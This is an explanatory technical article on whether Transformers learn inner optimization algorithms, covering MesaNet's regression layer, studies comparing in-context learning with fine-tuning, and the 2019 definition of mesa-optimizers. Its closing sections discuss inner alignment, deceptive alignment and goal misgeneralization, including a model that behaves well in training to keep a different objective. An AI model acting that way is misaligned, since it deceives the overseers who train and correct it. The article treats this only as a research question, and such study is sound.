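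They scored each model on perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next token, and on how much its loss fell between an early and a late position in the text. Mesa-layers beat linear attention on both measures in every configuration. The two-layer mesa hybrid roughly matched the pure softmax model, and the four-layer one came close. When they replaced the first layer with a hard-coded operation that shifts the keys by one position, a single mesa-layer performed about as well as a single softmax layer.

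Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't establish whether standard Transformers perform mesa-optimization, though they think the good scores suggest that it might happen. But a layer that uses ridge regression could also score similarly to softmax attention because both reduce the interference that hampers linear attention. Ridge regression does this by correcting for overlapping keys, while softmax attention does it by concentrating on a few tokens.

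### Making the layer trainable in parallel

The Sherman–Morrison recursion has to process a sequence one token at a time. This isn't a problem when a model generates text, since it produces tokens one at a time anyway, and the memory the recursion needs doesn't grow with the length of the text. During training, the whole sequence is available at once, but the recursion can't process many positions together, which modern chips need to run efficiently.

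Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) report in *MesaNet* that the original layer was about ten times slower to train in a model of roughly 400 million parameters. Its perplexity was also about 23 per cent worse, which they attribute to its lack of forget gates. A forget gate $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older tokens. The recursion works poorly with forget gates because it divides $R$ by $\gamma_t$ at every step, so the entries of $R$ can grow without limit. It also shrinks the ridge penalty along with the data.

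Their new version drops the recursion for the inverse and stores two running sums instead:

$$G_t = \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, G_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, H_{t-1} ,$$

where the input gate $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new token counts. The output is $G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties. To avoid inverting anything, the layer solves $(H_t + \Lambda)\,x = q_t$ by the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that chooses each search direction so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

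The expensive part of an iteration is multiplying $H_t$ by the current search direction $p$. With the input gates absorbed into the keys, this product is

$$H_t\, p = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\, k_i\, (k_i \cdot p),$$

where $\zeta_{ti}$ is the product of all forget gates after position $i$. The formula is gated linear attention, with the keys doubling as values and $p$ as the query. Fast parallel code for this operation already existed, and the team reused it for each of the 30 iterations in their standard set-up.

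MesaNet's layer therefore closely resembles the construction in Proposition 2, which solves the same kind of equation with one linear attention layer per iteration. But MesaNet's conjugate gradient method computes its step sizes from the data, whereas the trained linear networks had step sizes fixed in their weights. Programmers also wrote MesaNet's iteration by hand.

### Language models with up to a billion parameters

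The team trained models with about 140, 440 and 940 million parameters on 15 or 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public text dataset. All models processed sequences of 2,048 tokens and shared one architecture except for the layer that moves information between tokens. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each main model. The comparison models were a softmax Transformer and several recurrent models, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory.

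The reasoning benchmarks needed some sorting first. On many popular ones, softmax attention restricted to the last four tokens scored almost as well as full attention (48.2 against 48.8 per cent on average at the middle size), so those benchmarks barely test the use of context. The table leaves them out. It gives results for the middle size after 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity, average of six datasets | Reasoning that needs context (%) | Recall from context (%) | Word unscrambling (%) | Translation (BLEU score) |
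|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 16.05 | 39.5 | 36.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| DeltaNet | 16.00 | 39.7 | 35.2 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 15.79 | 40.2 | 36.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| MesaNet | 15.67 | 40.9 | 39.3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Softmax, last 1,024 tokens only | 15.88 | 41.3 | 38.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Softmax Transformer | 15.66 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

MesaNet scored best among the recurrent models in the table and matched the Transformer's perplexity. It did clearly worse than the Transformer on recall, which requires finding a fact stated earlier in the text, and on translation from examples. At the largest size, the recall gap was just as wide (41.8 per cent against the Transformer's 52.3), but MesaNet did better at unscrambling words (10.1 per cent against 7.0).

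Despite equal average perplexity, the two models also differed between early and late tokens. MesaNet predicted better than the Transformer at the beginning of a sequence and kept its lead beyond the 512th token, but the Transformer was better later on. A softmax layer keeps every key and value, while a MesaNet head has only its two matrices and may already have lost a detail by the time a later question makes it relevant. More solver iterations can't fix this, because the exact solution is already the best linear memory in the squared-error sense.

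On texts of about 4,000 tokens, twice the training length, the largest Transformer's average perplexity rose to about 60, while MesaNet's was about 12. But softmax attention over the last 1,024 tokens also scored about 12, so a model doesn't need an inner optimizer to get this advantage.

The condition number matters on real text too. In almost every layer, most heads had regression problems with a low and steady condition number, but in one or two heads it grew with the length of the sequence. Running fewer iterations in every head mainly hurt predictions for later tokens. When each head instead stopped at a relative error of $10^{-4}$, it ran about nine iterations on average, and the model did as well as with 30. This still takes several times as much arithmetic as linear attention, but generation speed remained competitive because memory access is the main bottleneck during generation.

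### How completely each layer solves its problem

In their comparison of recurrent layers, von Oswald and colleagues describe each one by the loss it reduces and the update it makes. The layers differ in how much data the loss covers and how far each update lowers it:

| Layer | Data in the inner loss | Work done per update |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Latest pair | One gradient step on a loss that rewards agreement without limit |
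| DeltaNet | Latest pair | One gradient step on the squared error |
| Longhorn | Latest pair, with a penalty for changing the model | Exact solution |
| Test-time-training layers | A batch of pairs | One gradient step, to which Titans adds momentum |
| Atlas | A sliding window of recent pairs | One step of a method related to Muon |
| MesaNet | All pairs so far, with older ones faded | Solution to a chosen accuracy |

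Test-time-training layers use a small model as their memory, and that model keeps learning as the input arrives. Solving the inner model's learning problem exactly may not achieve much. In Longhorn, the problem contains only the newest key-value pair and a penalty for moving away from the previous model, so the exact solution is a delta-rule step with a particular learning rate, $\beta/(1+\beta\lVert k \rVert^2)$ in the simplest case. Atlas and some other test-time-training layers can use a small neural network as the inner model. This can represent more than a matrix can, but there is no general formula for its best weights. The mesa-layer can solve its problem exactly only because its inner model is linear.

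The scores suggest that a fuller solution helps, though less than the ranking alone implies. DeltaNet had no forget gate in these experiments, so the fairest comparison is among the three layers that had both gates. Moving from gated linear attention to Gated DeltaNet lowered average perplexity by 0.26, and moving on to MesaNet lowered it by another 0.12. Gated DeltaNet's single error-correcting step did not improve recall, while MesaNet's full solution raised it by about three percentage points.

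The solver is also a disadvantage on some tasks, such as parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Some recurrent layers can learn parity if their forget gates can be negative, but negative gates can leave the mesa-layer's regression without a well-defined solution. The team avoided this problem by forcing the penalties in $\Lambda$ to be at least 49, which makes the layer behave almost like linear attention. With negative gates allowed, the layer then solved parity perfectly, but the team considers this workaround undesirable because it gives up the benefit of the solver.

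In 2026, researchers also applied these update rules to the base optimizer. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from an old identity. If gradient descent trains a linear layer on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the layer's output for a new input $q$ is

$$W_T\, q = W_0\, q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\, (x_t \cdot q),$$

where $v_t$ is the error signal at step $t$ times the learning rate. An ordinary weight matrix is therefore linear attention over the whole training history. Replacing that linear attention with the DeltaNet or MesaNet update gives new optimizers for conventional networks, and Schlegel and colleagues found them competitive with Muon. They also tried attention functions that no fixed matrix can reproduce, but then the network has to store something for every training example and grows as it learns.

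### Built-in and learned optimizers

In a MesaNet, the designers chose the squared-error loss and the algorithm that minimizes it. Training determines the keys, values, gates and penalties, which set the regression problem the layer solves. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction when they relate their design to mesa-optimization, saying that training discovers the inner objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". In the linear self-attention experiments, by contrast, the architecture did not require a gradient step on the squared error, and training produced the matrices that perform one.

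MesaNet shows that an inner optimizer is useful for predicting text, at least in models of up to about a billion parameters. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training would favour one, since a circuit that fits a model to the context could lower the loss. But it is only weak evidence that training would produce one, because softmax attention offers other ways to lower the loss, including direct retrieval. The gap in recall shows that standard Transformers can do things that a fixed-size regression memory can't. On the synthetic sequences, the hybrid with a mesa-layer set a performance limit that deeper Transformers approached, but MesaNet sets no such limit on text.

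A built-in solver doesn't guarantee that a network learns the task from its context. In a control experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used the same matrix for all sequences. Even a network with a single mesa-layer apparently stored that matrix in its slow weights, although the solver ran at every position.

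## Evidence from pretrained language models

The trained networks whose computations match gradient descent all learned from synthetic data. These results don't establish whether an ordinary Transformer trained on text does anything similar, and von Oswald and colleagues have answered that question with varying confidence.

In the 2023 abstract of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that mesa-optimization might explain both Transformers' strong performance and in-context learning in large language models. They were more cautious in the rest of the paper. In the discussion, they restricted their findings to simple linear prediction tasks and thought it unlikely that solving least-squares problems by gradient descent is a universal explanation of trained Transformers. The narrower 2024 abstract is therefore closer to what they had already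 conceded in 2023, though in the new version they still interpreted the first layer of an induction circuit as one stage of a larger circuit for mesa-optimization. The listing for their workshop poster also kept the original abstract.

They had a little direct evidence from text. In their small models trained on the Pile, early layers learned to attend to the current token and its close neighbours, much as on the synthetic sequences. The patterns were more complicated, which the group attributed to a word depending on more than the word before it. Training on text therefore seems to produce token binding, but the group did not establish what later layers do with the combined tokens.

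### In-context learning as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim. They argued that in-context learning in a GPT model is an implicit form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a network's weights on examples of a task. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the example tokens and $X$ those of the question. Without the softmax, an attention head's output for a query $q$ is

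$$\big(\, W_V X (W_K X)^\top + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top \,\big)\, q .$$

The first term is what the head would compute without examples. The second acts like a change to the matrix in the first term. Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes a matrix by adding products of error signals and inputs, so Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x'_i$, which play the role of the error signals, "meta-gradients".

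This algebra holds for any linear attention layer, even one with random weights. The second term is a gradient step on the errors in the examples only if the values contain those errors. The one-layer regression construction meets that condition because its $W_V$ computes the errors. Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't require the values to contain errors, so their claim depends on experiments.

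The experiments used language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. For comparison, the models were fine-tuned on the same examples in the same order, in a single pass that updated only the key and value matrices. Averaged over the datasets, the smaller model's accuracy was 55 per cent without examples, 64 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy by less than half as much as including the examples in the prompt.

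Dai and colleagues then took the questions that fine-tuning had corrected and measured what share of them in-context learning also got right. The average was 86 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. In-context learning was accurate in general, which makes this overlap less impressive. On the sentiment dataset SST2, for example, the smaller model with examples in the prompt correctly answered 92.7 per cent of all questions and 91.8 per cent of those that fine-tuning had corrected.

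They also measured how the examples changed each layer's attention output and how fine-tuning changed it. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with roughly zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention scores within the question more similar to those of in-context learning.

### Corrected measures and untrained networks

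Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that even unrelated changes can score well on the first of these internal measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes. Suppose the original output is $z$, and that in-context learning and fine-tuning add two random vectors, $r$ and $r'$. Each is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$, and all three vectors are perpendicular. The two changes then have nothing in common. But both new outputs are twice as long as $z$, so after scaling the changes become

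$$\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

which share the term $-z$ and have a cosine similarity of 1/4. That is higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, Deutch and colleagues' average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The model reads the same question in every setting, so its attention scores are similar to begin with. Deutch and colleagues therefore compared the changes in the scores rather than the scores themselves.

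Their most damaging test used networks that had never been trained. Such a network can't learn in context, so any similarity between the two kinds of change must come from the architecture or from the measure. The table averages their results over five datasets:

| Network | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 0.09 | 0.22 |
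| Trained embeddings and normalization only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| No training | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model did no better than the untrained one on attention outputs. It had a higher average on attention scores, although most of its lead came from a single dataset. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well overall, which is slightly too strong for attention scores.

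They also identified a structural difference that affects any comparison between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning. When a Transformer processes a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the error signal travels backwards from the output, so the update to a layer also depends on the layers above. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent without this backward flow, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and its weights change to reduce only that prediction's error.

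This version resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its average similarities were still low, at 0.17 for attention outputs (up from 0.10) and 0.34 for attention scores (up from 0.27). Deutch and colleagues warn that the gain may have an irrelevant cause, such as their method's much larger updates.

The restriction does not weaken the linear self-attention theory, because an inner linear model has a simple gradient that a layer can compute from the tokens it receives. Deutch and colleagues stress that Dai's group and von Oswald's group use "gradient descent" differently. For Dai's group it changes the Transformer itself, while for von Oswald's group it changes a small model that exists only while the Transformer reads the prompt. The negative results from Deutch and colleagues concern the first use.

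### Two hypotheses about equivalence

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, criticized both ideas. They begin by separating two hypotheses:

1. For any weights that result from ordinary pretraining, and for any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or on part of it.
2. For a given task, there are some weights for which in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.

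The constructions prove the second hypothesis for linear regression. Shen and colleagues argue that researchers have treated such results as support for the first, and rightly warn that a network's ability to run an algorithm is no evidence that it learns to do so in pretraining. But the first hypothesis is so broad that a single exception refutes it, and they accept that it may be too strong. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest something between the two hypotheses, that training on text might produce an inner optimizer in some layers and for some tasks. An argument against the first hypothesis need not count against this suggestion.

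### Sparse weights

In one argument, Shen and colleagues compare the constructed matrices with those of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. They assume 4,096 slots for the input and 4,096 for the target. In the one-layer construction, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ would then each have 4,096 nonzero entries out of about 67 million, so more than 99.99 per cent of their entries would be zero, as would about 75 per cent of those in $W_V$. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA's matrices and found far fewer than the construction implies. GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, gave a similar result.

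The construction has so many zeros only because it puts the input and the target in separate slots. Take a token with one number for each, so that

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If an earlier layer rotates every token by 45 degrees, the matrix that does the same job is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no zeros at all. A language model has no reason to keep inputs and targets in separate slots. Even without a rotation, only the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ matters, so one can multiply $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and let $W_Q$ undo it. Both matrices can then be dense while the layer still takes exactly the same gradient step. The sparsity measurements therefore tell us almost nothing about whether LLaMA contains such a layer.

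Two related objections are also weak. Shen and colleagues point out that the construction sets $P = \frac{\eta}{N}I$, which depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none. With no examples, however, the layer has nothing to add up. Dividing by $N$ also isn't essential, since the next-token construction uses a sum with a fixed $\eta$. A fixed step size does make the method less accurate on prompts of unusual length, as the theorems about trained layers predict.

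They also followed GPT-J from 310,000 to 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing while its in-context learning stayed about the same, so they argue that no single setting of the weights can explain the ability. They are right, but many settings implement the same algorithm. Their measurement also averages over all the attention matrices, most of which may have nothing to do with in-context learning.

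### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' argument about order is stronger. They prove that if an algorithm always makes the same predictions as in-context learning, reordering the examples must change the predictions of both by the same amount. Gradient descent on the average loss doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so if order affects the predictions of in-context learning, the two can't be equivalent.

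The order of the examples in a prompt affects the output of pretrained language models. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used small batches, which make it sensitive to order. The same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

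The theorem is correct, and the measurements rule out any algorithm that ignores the order of the examples as a full account of these models. Shen and colleagues also apply the argument to inner optimizers, assuming that these ignore order too. That assumption holds for a single linear attention layer, because its prediction for the final query is a sum over all the examples, but it fails for a stack of such layers under a causal mask.

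The earlier example of a causal stack shows this. If the input $(1,0)$ with target 1 comes first and $(1,1)$ with target 2 comes second, an infinitely deep stack ends with the weights $(1.5, 0.5)$. In the opposite order, it ends with $(1,1)$, because the first example gives those weights and they already fit the second. For the query $(0,1)$, the prediction is 0.5 in the first order and 1 in the second, although the layers and the examples are the same.

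The spurious pairs that token binding creates also cause order effects. Reordering the examples changes these pairs, so even an exact least-squares solver would give a different answer.

Deutch and colleagues reply more simply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time, as in Dai's experiments. Shen and colleagues tested such variants and still found in-context learning more sensitive. However, they trained for 200 passes, measured sensitivity only every 20 passes, and found that gradient descent became less sensitive as training continued. Because a Transformer processes its prompt once, the fairest comparison would be with a single pass, where order should matter most.

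So the order argument doesn't rule out an inner optimizer. But those who propose one still have to explain the size of the order effects in language models, which none of them has predicted.

### Comparing predictions in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning and fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from four datasets: AGNews, SST-2 and two for judging whether one statement follows from another. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes and tested it without any examples in the prompt. They changed all the weights in one version, and only the $W_V$ matrix of a single layer in two others, one using a layer near the top of the network and the other a layer in the middle.

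The researchers also compared the ten tokens to which each method gave the highest probability, because methods with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. One measure was the share of tokens that appeared in both lists. Another compared the probabilities of the shared tokens and lowered the score when few were shared. For reference, the researchers compared the predictions of in-context learning before and after reordering the examples.

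Shen and colleagues report a clear gap between in-context learning and every kind of fine-tuning on all three measures. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions less than switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning did. With a single example, some version of fine-tuning was about as accurate as in-context learning on each dataset, but the version differed from dataset to dataset. On AGNews, the gap changed little between models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

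Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well. When Shen and colleagues raised the number of examples from 8 to 512, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent on AGNews and from 49 to 75 per cent on SST-2. They suggest that fine-tuning overfits when there are only a few examples, whereas in-context learning may use the examples to recognize a task the model has already learned.

Models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also mostly disagreed with one another, so a low token overlap with in-context learning does not rule out every form of gradient descent. But Dai and colleagues' claim holds only if some form of fine-tuning matches in-context learning, and neither the three versions here nor Deutch and colleagues' layer-by-layer method came close.

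The experiment is much less informative about an inner linear model. Shen and colleagues chose $W_V$ because the one-layer construction stores the initial model $w_0$ there. But in that construction, $W_V$ uses $w_0$ only to compute errors on the examples. The initial prediction for the query is already in the query's token, so if the prompt contains no examples, changing $w_0$ in $W_V$ has no effect on the prediction. Even if LLaMA contained exactly this layer, fine-tuning its $W_V$ and testing it without examples would not reproduce what the layer does in context. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search for the right part of the model.

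Their most lasting objection concerns the training data. In the regression experiments, every prompt is a list of inputs and targets from the same family of tasks later used to test the network, and text contains nothing so regular. The few-shot tests of the sequence models answer part of this objection, but the design of the synthetic sequences still favoured an inner linear model, and nobody knows whether training on text does too.

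### Mechanisms found in language models

The silencing experiments of 2025 provide causal evidence for induction heads in models trained on text. These heads may also do more than copy. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studied small Transformers trained on random sequences in which the next token depends on the previous $k$ tokens. Earlier work on such sequences described the induction circuit as a counter that finds exact repetitions of the last $k$ tokens and tallies what came next. Long exact repetitions are rare, so a counter often has few matches to tally.

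D'Angelo and colleagues proved that the circuit can also use partial matches. In their construction, the probability of a token $m$ is proportional to

$$\frac{c}{|V|} + \sum_{s\,:\,x_s = m} \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big).$$

The outer sum runs over earlier occurrences of $m$. $M_s$ is the set of places at which the $k$ tokens before that occurrence agree with the latest $k$ tokens, and $\beta_r$ is the network's weight for a match at place $r$. If $k = 2$ and both weights are 2, a full match counts for about 55, a match in one place for about 7 and no match for 1, so one full match has the same influence as about seven partial ones. With weights of 10, a full match has the same influence as about 22,000 partial ones, and the circuit becomes an exact counter again.

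The constant $c$ comes from a marker at the start of the sequence and spreads some probability over the whole vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. Both devices were standard in statistical language models before neural networks. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained networks, and these networks matched or outperformed the classical methods in the settings tested.

This circuit's first layer copies the previous $k$ tokens into the current one, just as the networks trained on partly observed sequences joined several elements together. The second layer takes a weighted average. The circuit adapts to its context and handles sparse data sensibly, but it doesn't fit a linear model or reduce an error step by step. Good in-context prediction on discrete tokens is therefore not evidence that a model runs a regression internally.

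Task vectors are another candidate mechanism. Two 2023 papers cited by Deutch and colleagues, *In-context learning creates task vectors* and *Function vectors in large language models*, propose that a model compresses the examples into a single vector, which then steers it to perform the task. This would fit Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the examples help a model recognize a task it already knows.

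Gibson and colleagues also use the term "task vector" for the summary that their small networks compute when they identify a memorized Markov chain. They show that a circuit of this type can, with a suitable architecture, predict new chains as well as an induction circuit does, so task vectors aren't limited to memorized tasks. However, the idea that one vector at one position represents the task may be too simple, because interventions at a single position have failed to transfer a task to another prompt.

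D'Angelo's, Gibson's and von Oswald's groups all used synthetic sequences in these experiments, so it is unclear how much of a language model's behaviour their results explain. None of the studies discussed here identifies a least-squares circuit in a model trained on text.

Repeating an example could help distinguish regression from retrieval in such a model. Retrieval by weighted average would double the example's influence relative to the others, while least-squares regression would be unaffected if one linear model fits every example exactly. A head whose output stayed the same when examples were repeated in ordinary text would be a good place to look for an inner regression, although researchers would still have to rule out that it simply ignores repeated tokens.

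## Whether the learned algorithms count as mesa-optimizers

The case for an inner regression algorithm is strongest in small linear networks, so they are the best place to test whether the term "mesa-optimizer" applies. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search through a space of candidates using an objective explicitly represented inside the system. They also admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

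### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, which here are the weights of a linear model. But whether the network ever contains such a weight vector depends on the order in which a computer does the arithmetic. If it first adds up the products $v_i k_i^\top$, the fitted weights appear as a row of the resulting matrix, up to a constant. If it first computes the dot products $k_i \cdot q_j$, it gets the same prediction without ever computing the weights. The definition concerns the algorithm that the system physically runs, so on a strict reading the same trained layer could count as an optimizer under the first order but not the second.

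The search clause is harder to satisfy. A single layer computes one candidate from a formula and doesn't compare it with any others. A deep stack fits the clause better, because each layer uses the errors left by the previous one to improve the candidate, which is local search in the same sense as ordinary gradient descent. But a network that divides a covariance by a variance, as in Hagiwara's construction, reaches the minimum directly, without trying any candidates. It would be odd not to call that network a mesa-optimizer if a slower one that reaches the same answer counts as one.

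The one-layer construction computes the gradient of its objective, the squared error, but never the squared error itself. Some related networks do compute their loss. In Zhang and Cao's classification layer, the denominator of the softmax is exactly $N L(\theta)$. In the linear networks trained on varying noise, one term contains the sum of the squared targets, which in the first layer is a constant multiple of the zero model's loss. Both kinds of network use this number only for scaling, not to choose between candidates. A test that looks for the literal value of the loss would therefore classify networks differently even when they work in much the same way.

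### Can the layer be given another objective?

The debate over whether the learned algorithms count as mesa-optimizers took place on an Alignment Forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The commenter davidad called the 2022 result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The post's author thought earlier work on learned reinforcement-learning algorithms already counted as such evidence, and was more interested that the new paper had identified a mechanism.

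Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that a program that can differentiate any function it receives is different from a program that computes one fixed function that happens to be a derivative. The trained layers are the second kind. They implement "gradient descent on squared error" as a single block, so nobody can replace the squared error with another loss. Unless an optimizer is required to have a replaceable objective, or something similar, nostalgebraist argued, calling a system an optimizer is vacuous, since for any program one can invent a function that is maximal when the program does whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same problem with bottle caps, which perfectly "optimize" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They avoid it by requiring that the objective be inside the system.

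The one-layer weights are simple enough to check the objection. For a general loss $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(w \cdot x_i - y_i)$, a gradient step is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i \ell'(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

$W_V$ has to supply the factor $\ell'$ and can only compute linear functions of a token, so $\ell'$ must be linear and $\ell$ quadratic. For the absolute error, $\ell'$ is the sign of the error, which no choice of matrices in a linear attention layer can produce. A non-quadratic loss would therefore require different components as well as different weights. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.2, one step from zero predicts 1.0 for the query on the squared error and 0.6 on the absolute error. Doubling both targets raises the squared-error prediction to 2.0 but leaves the absolute-error prediction at 0.6.

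So nostalgebraist is right about the form of the loss. Within that form, the prompt can change the objective without changing the trained weights. Multiplying an example's input and target by $\sqrt{2}$ makes that example count twice in the squared error, and the layer's output matches a gradient step on the reweighted loss exactly. In a deep stack without a causal mask, the prompt can even turn least squares into ridge regression. This takes one made-up example per dimension, with input $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in that dimension and zero elsewhere, and target zero. The squared errors of these examples add up to the ridge penalty, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$.

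The requirement also excludes much ordinary software. A programmer who writes a regression routine often types in the formula $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$ rather than writing code that differentiates arbitrary functions. Most people would still say the routine runs gradient descent and optimizes something.

The post's author accepted that it makes sense to think of an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but was unsure whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it between three losses, or if only changing a parameter inside the network could do so. The author was also unsure how much of a circuit can change before it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target, and suspected that there may be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" or "deceptive alignment".

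For regression, it is easy to design a circuit in which one parameter selects the objective without changing the attention weights. An MLP with two hidden units clips every target to the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ before it reaches the one-layer construction with $w_0 = 0$. The layer then takes a gradient step on the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. A large $\delta$ gives the squared error, and a small one gives something close to a multiple of the absolute error. If adding two units turns a non-optimizer into an optimizer, the distinction is one of degree, and it seems better to say how far a given network can be retargeted than to argue over the label.

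### Fitting data and pursuing outcomes

In the same discussion, one commenter also accepted that the networks optimize something but thought that much of the worry about mesa-optimizers depends on which function they optimize. The commenter argued that if the function doesn't score outputs by their consequences in the world, arguments about power-seeking don't apply. Another commenter pointed out that the 2019 definition doesn't refer to consequences, and that a definition restricted to power-seeking systems would exclude the training procedure itself. The two sides agreed on the facts, since nobody claimed that a regression layer, which adjusts a linear model to fit numbers in its prompt, seeks power.

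The linear networks considerably weaken one objection to arguments about AI risk, which is that training might never build an optimization algorithm inside a network because such an algorithm might be too inefficient or too hard to find. They don't address another objection, that training might favour inner algorithms that only fit data over ones that pursue outcomes.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a mesa-optimizer's objective to match the base objective. In regression training, the base objective measures a whole network's error on queries, averaged over many prompts, while the mesa-objective measures one weight vector's error on the examples in a single prompt. Lowering the mesa-objective does not always lower the base objective. When the examples are noisy, fitting them perfectly makes predictions worse, so training leads the network to stop short of the minimum of its mesa-objective.

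The failures outside the training range also look different from the ones Hubinger and colleagues worry about. They describe a system that remains capable in new situations but turns out to have the wrong objective, like the agent that heads skilfully for red objects. When the one-layer network fails on wider inputs, it keeps its objective, since it still follows the gradient of the squared error, but it pursues that objective less competently because its step is too long.

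The nearest thing to an inner alignment failure in this literature comes from the earlier experiments, where the Transformers trained on sequences seemed to fit every pair of neighbouring elements, including the spurious pairs in prompts with labelled examples. If so, their mesa-objective matched the base objective in training but differed from it on the new prompts, although the solver still worked properly. The mismatch is harmless, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the shape of an error curve.

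Nothing in these networks resembles deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to keep a different objective for later. That would require the model to represent its own training process and plan around it, which a weight vector fitted to ten examples does not do.

Hubinger told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the 2019 paper defines optimizers by their internals because behaviour in training can't distinguish a model with an internal objective from a set of heuristics that produces the same outputs. Filan replied that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger agreed about the selection, but answered that the two kinds of model can generalize very differently, and that predicting which one training will produce requires asking which internals training favours. The regression experiments support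 his case for looking at internals, since behavioural tests often failed to distinguish one algorithm from another on ordinary prompts.

Others have objected that the 2019 definition is too narrow to support the argument for risk. People might not meet it, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes a function we try to maximize. A small network with no inner search can still learn to pursue the wrong goal. On this view, the danger is that abilities generalize when goals don't, whatever the mechanism, so it matters less whether a regression layer counts as a mesa-optimizer.

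### The conditions that favour a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of their 2019 work, ask which tasks and training methods make a mesa-optimizer likely. They start with a toy model. Training can spend $P$ bits of optimization on an environment with $N$ different situations. A network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it runs costs $f(x)$ bits of training to produce, and what remains is spread over all the situations. Training then favours

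$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

For example, if $f(x) = x^2$, the best value of $x$ is $N/2$, as long as $P$ is large enough to allow it. The more varied the environment, the greater the benefit of leaving the optimization to the trained network.

The regression experiments vary this condition most directly, and the prediction holds up well. The networks fitted a model in context when the tasks varied enough between prompts, and tended to memorize otherwise. The effect of weight decay in Raventós and colleagues' experiments also fits the 2019 paper's second idea, that pressure for simplicity favours a general method over a long list of answers.

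Hubinger and colleagues expected that larger networks, which can express more algorithms, would be more likely to contain an optimizer, but they also noted that a tight limit on size favours compressed solutions. The second effect was stronger in Raventós's experiments, where larger networks kept memorizing for longer. However, those networks were all big enough to do regression, and in networks too small for that, adding layers does allow more optimization steps.

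An optimizer also has to be reachable, meaning that training can get to it through small changes that mostly improve performance. In 2019, the worry was that a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it helped at all. Token binding, for example, copies a neighbouring token, which helps little until a later layer uses the pair. This may explain why it was so hard to learn in von Oswald's experiments.

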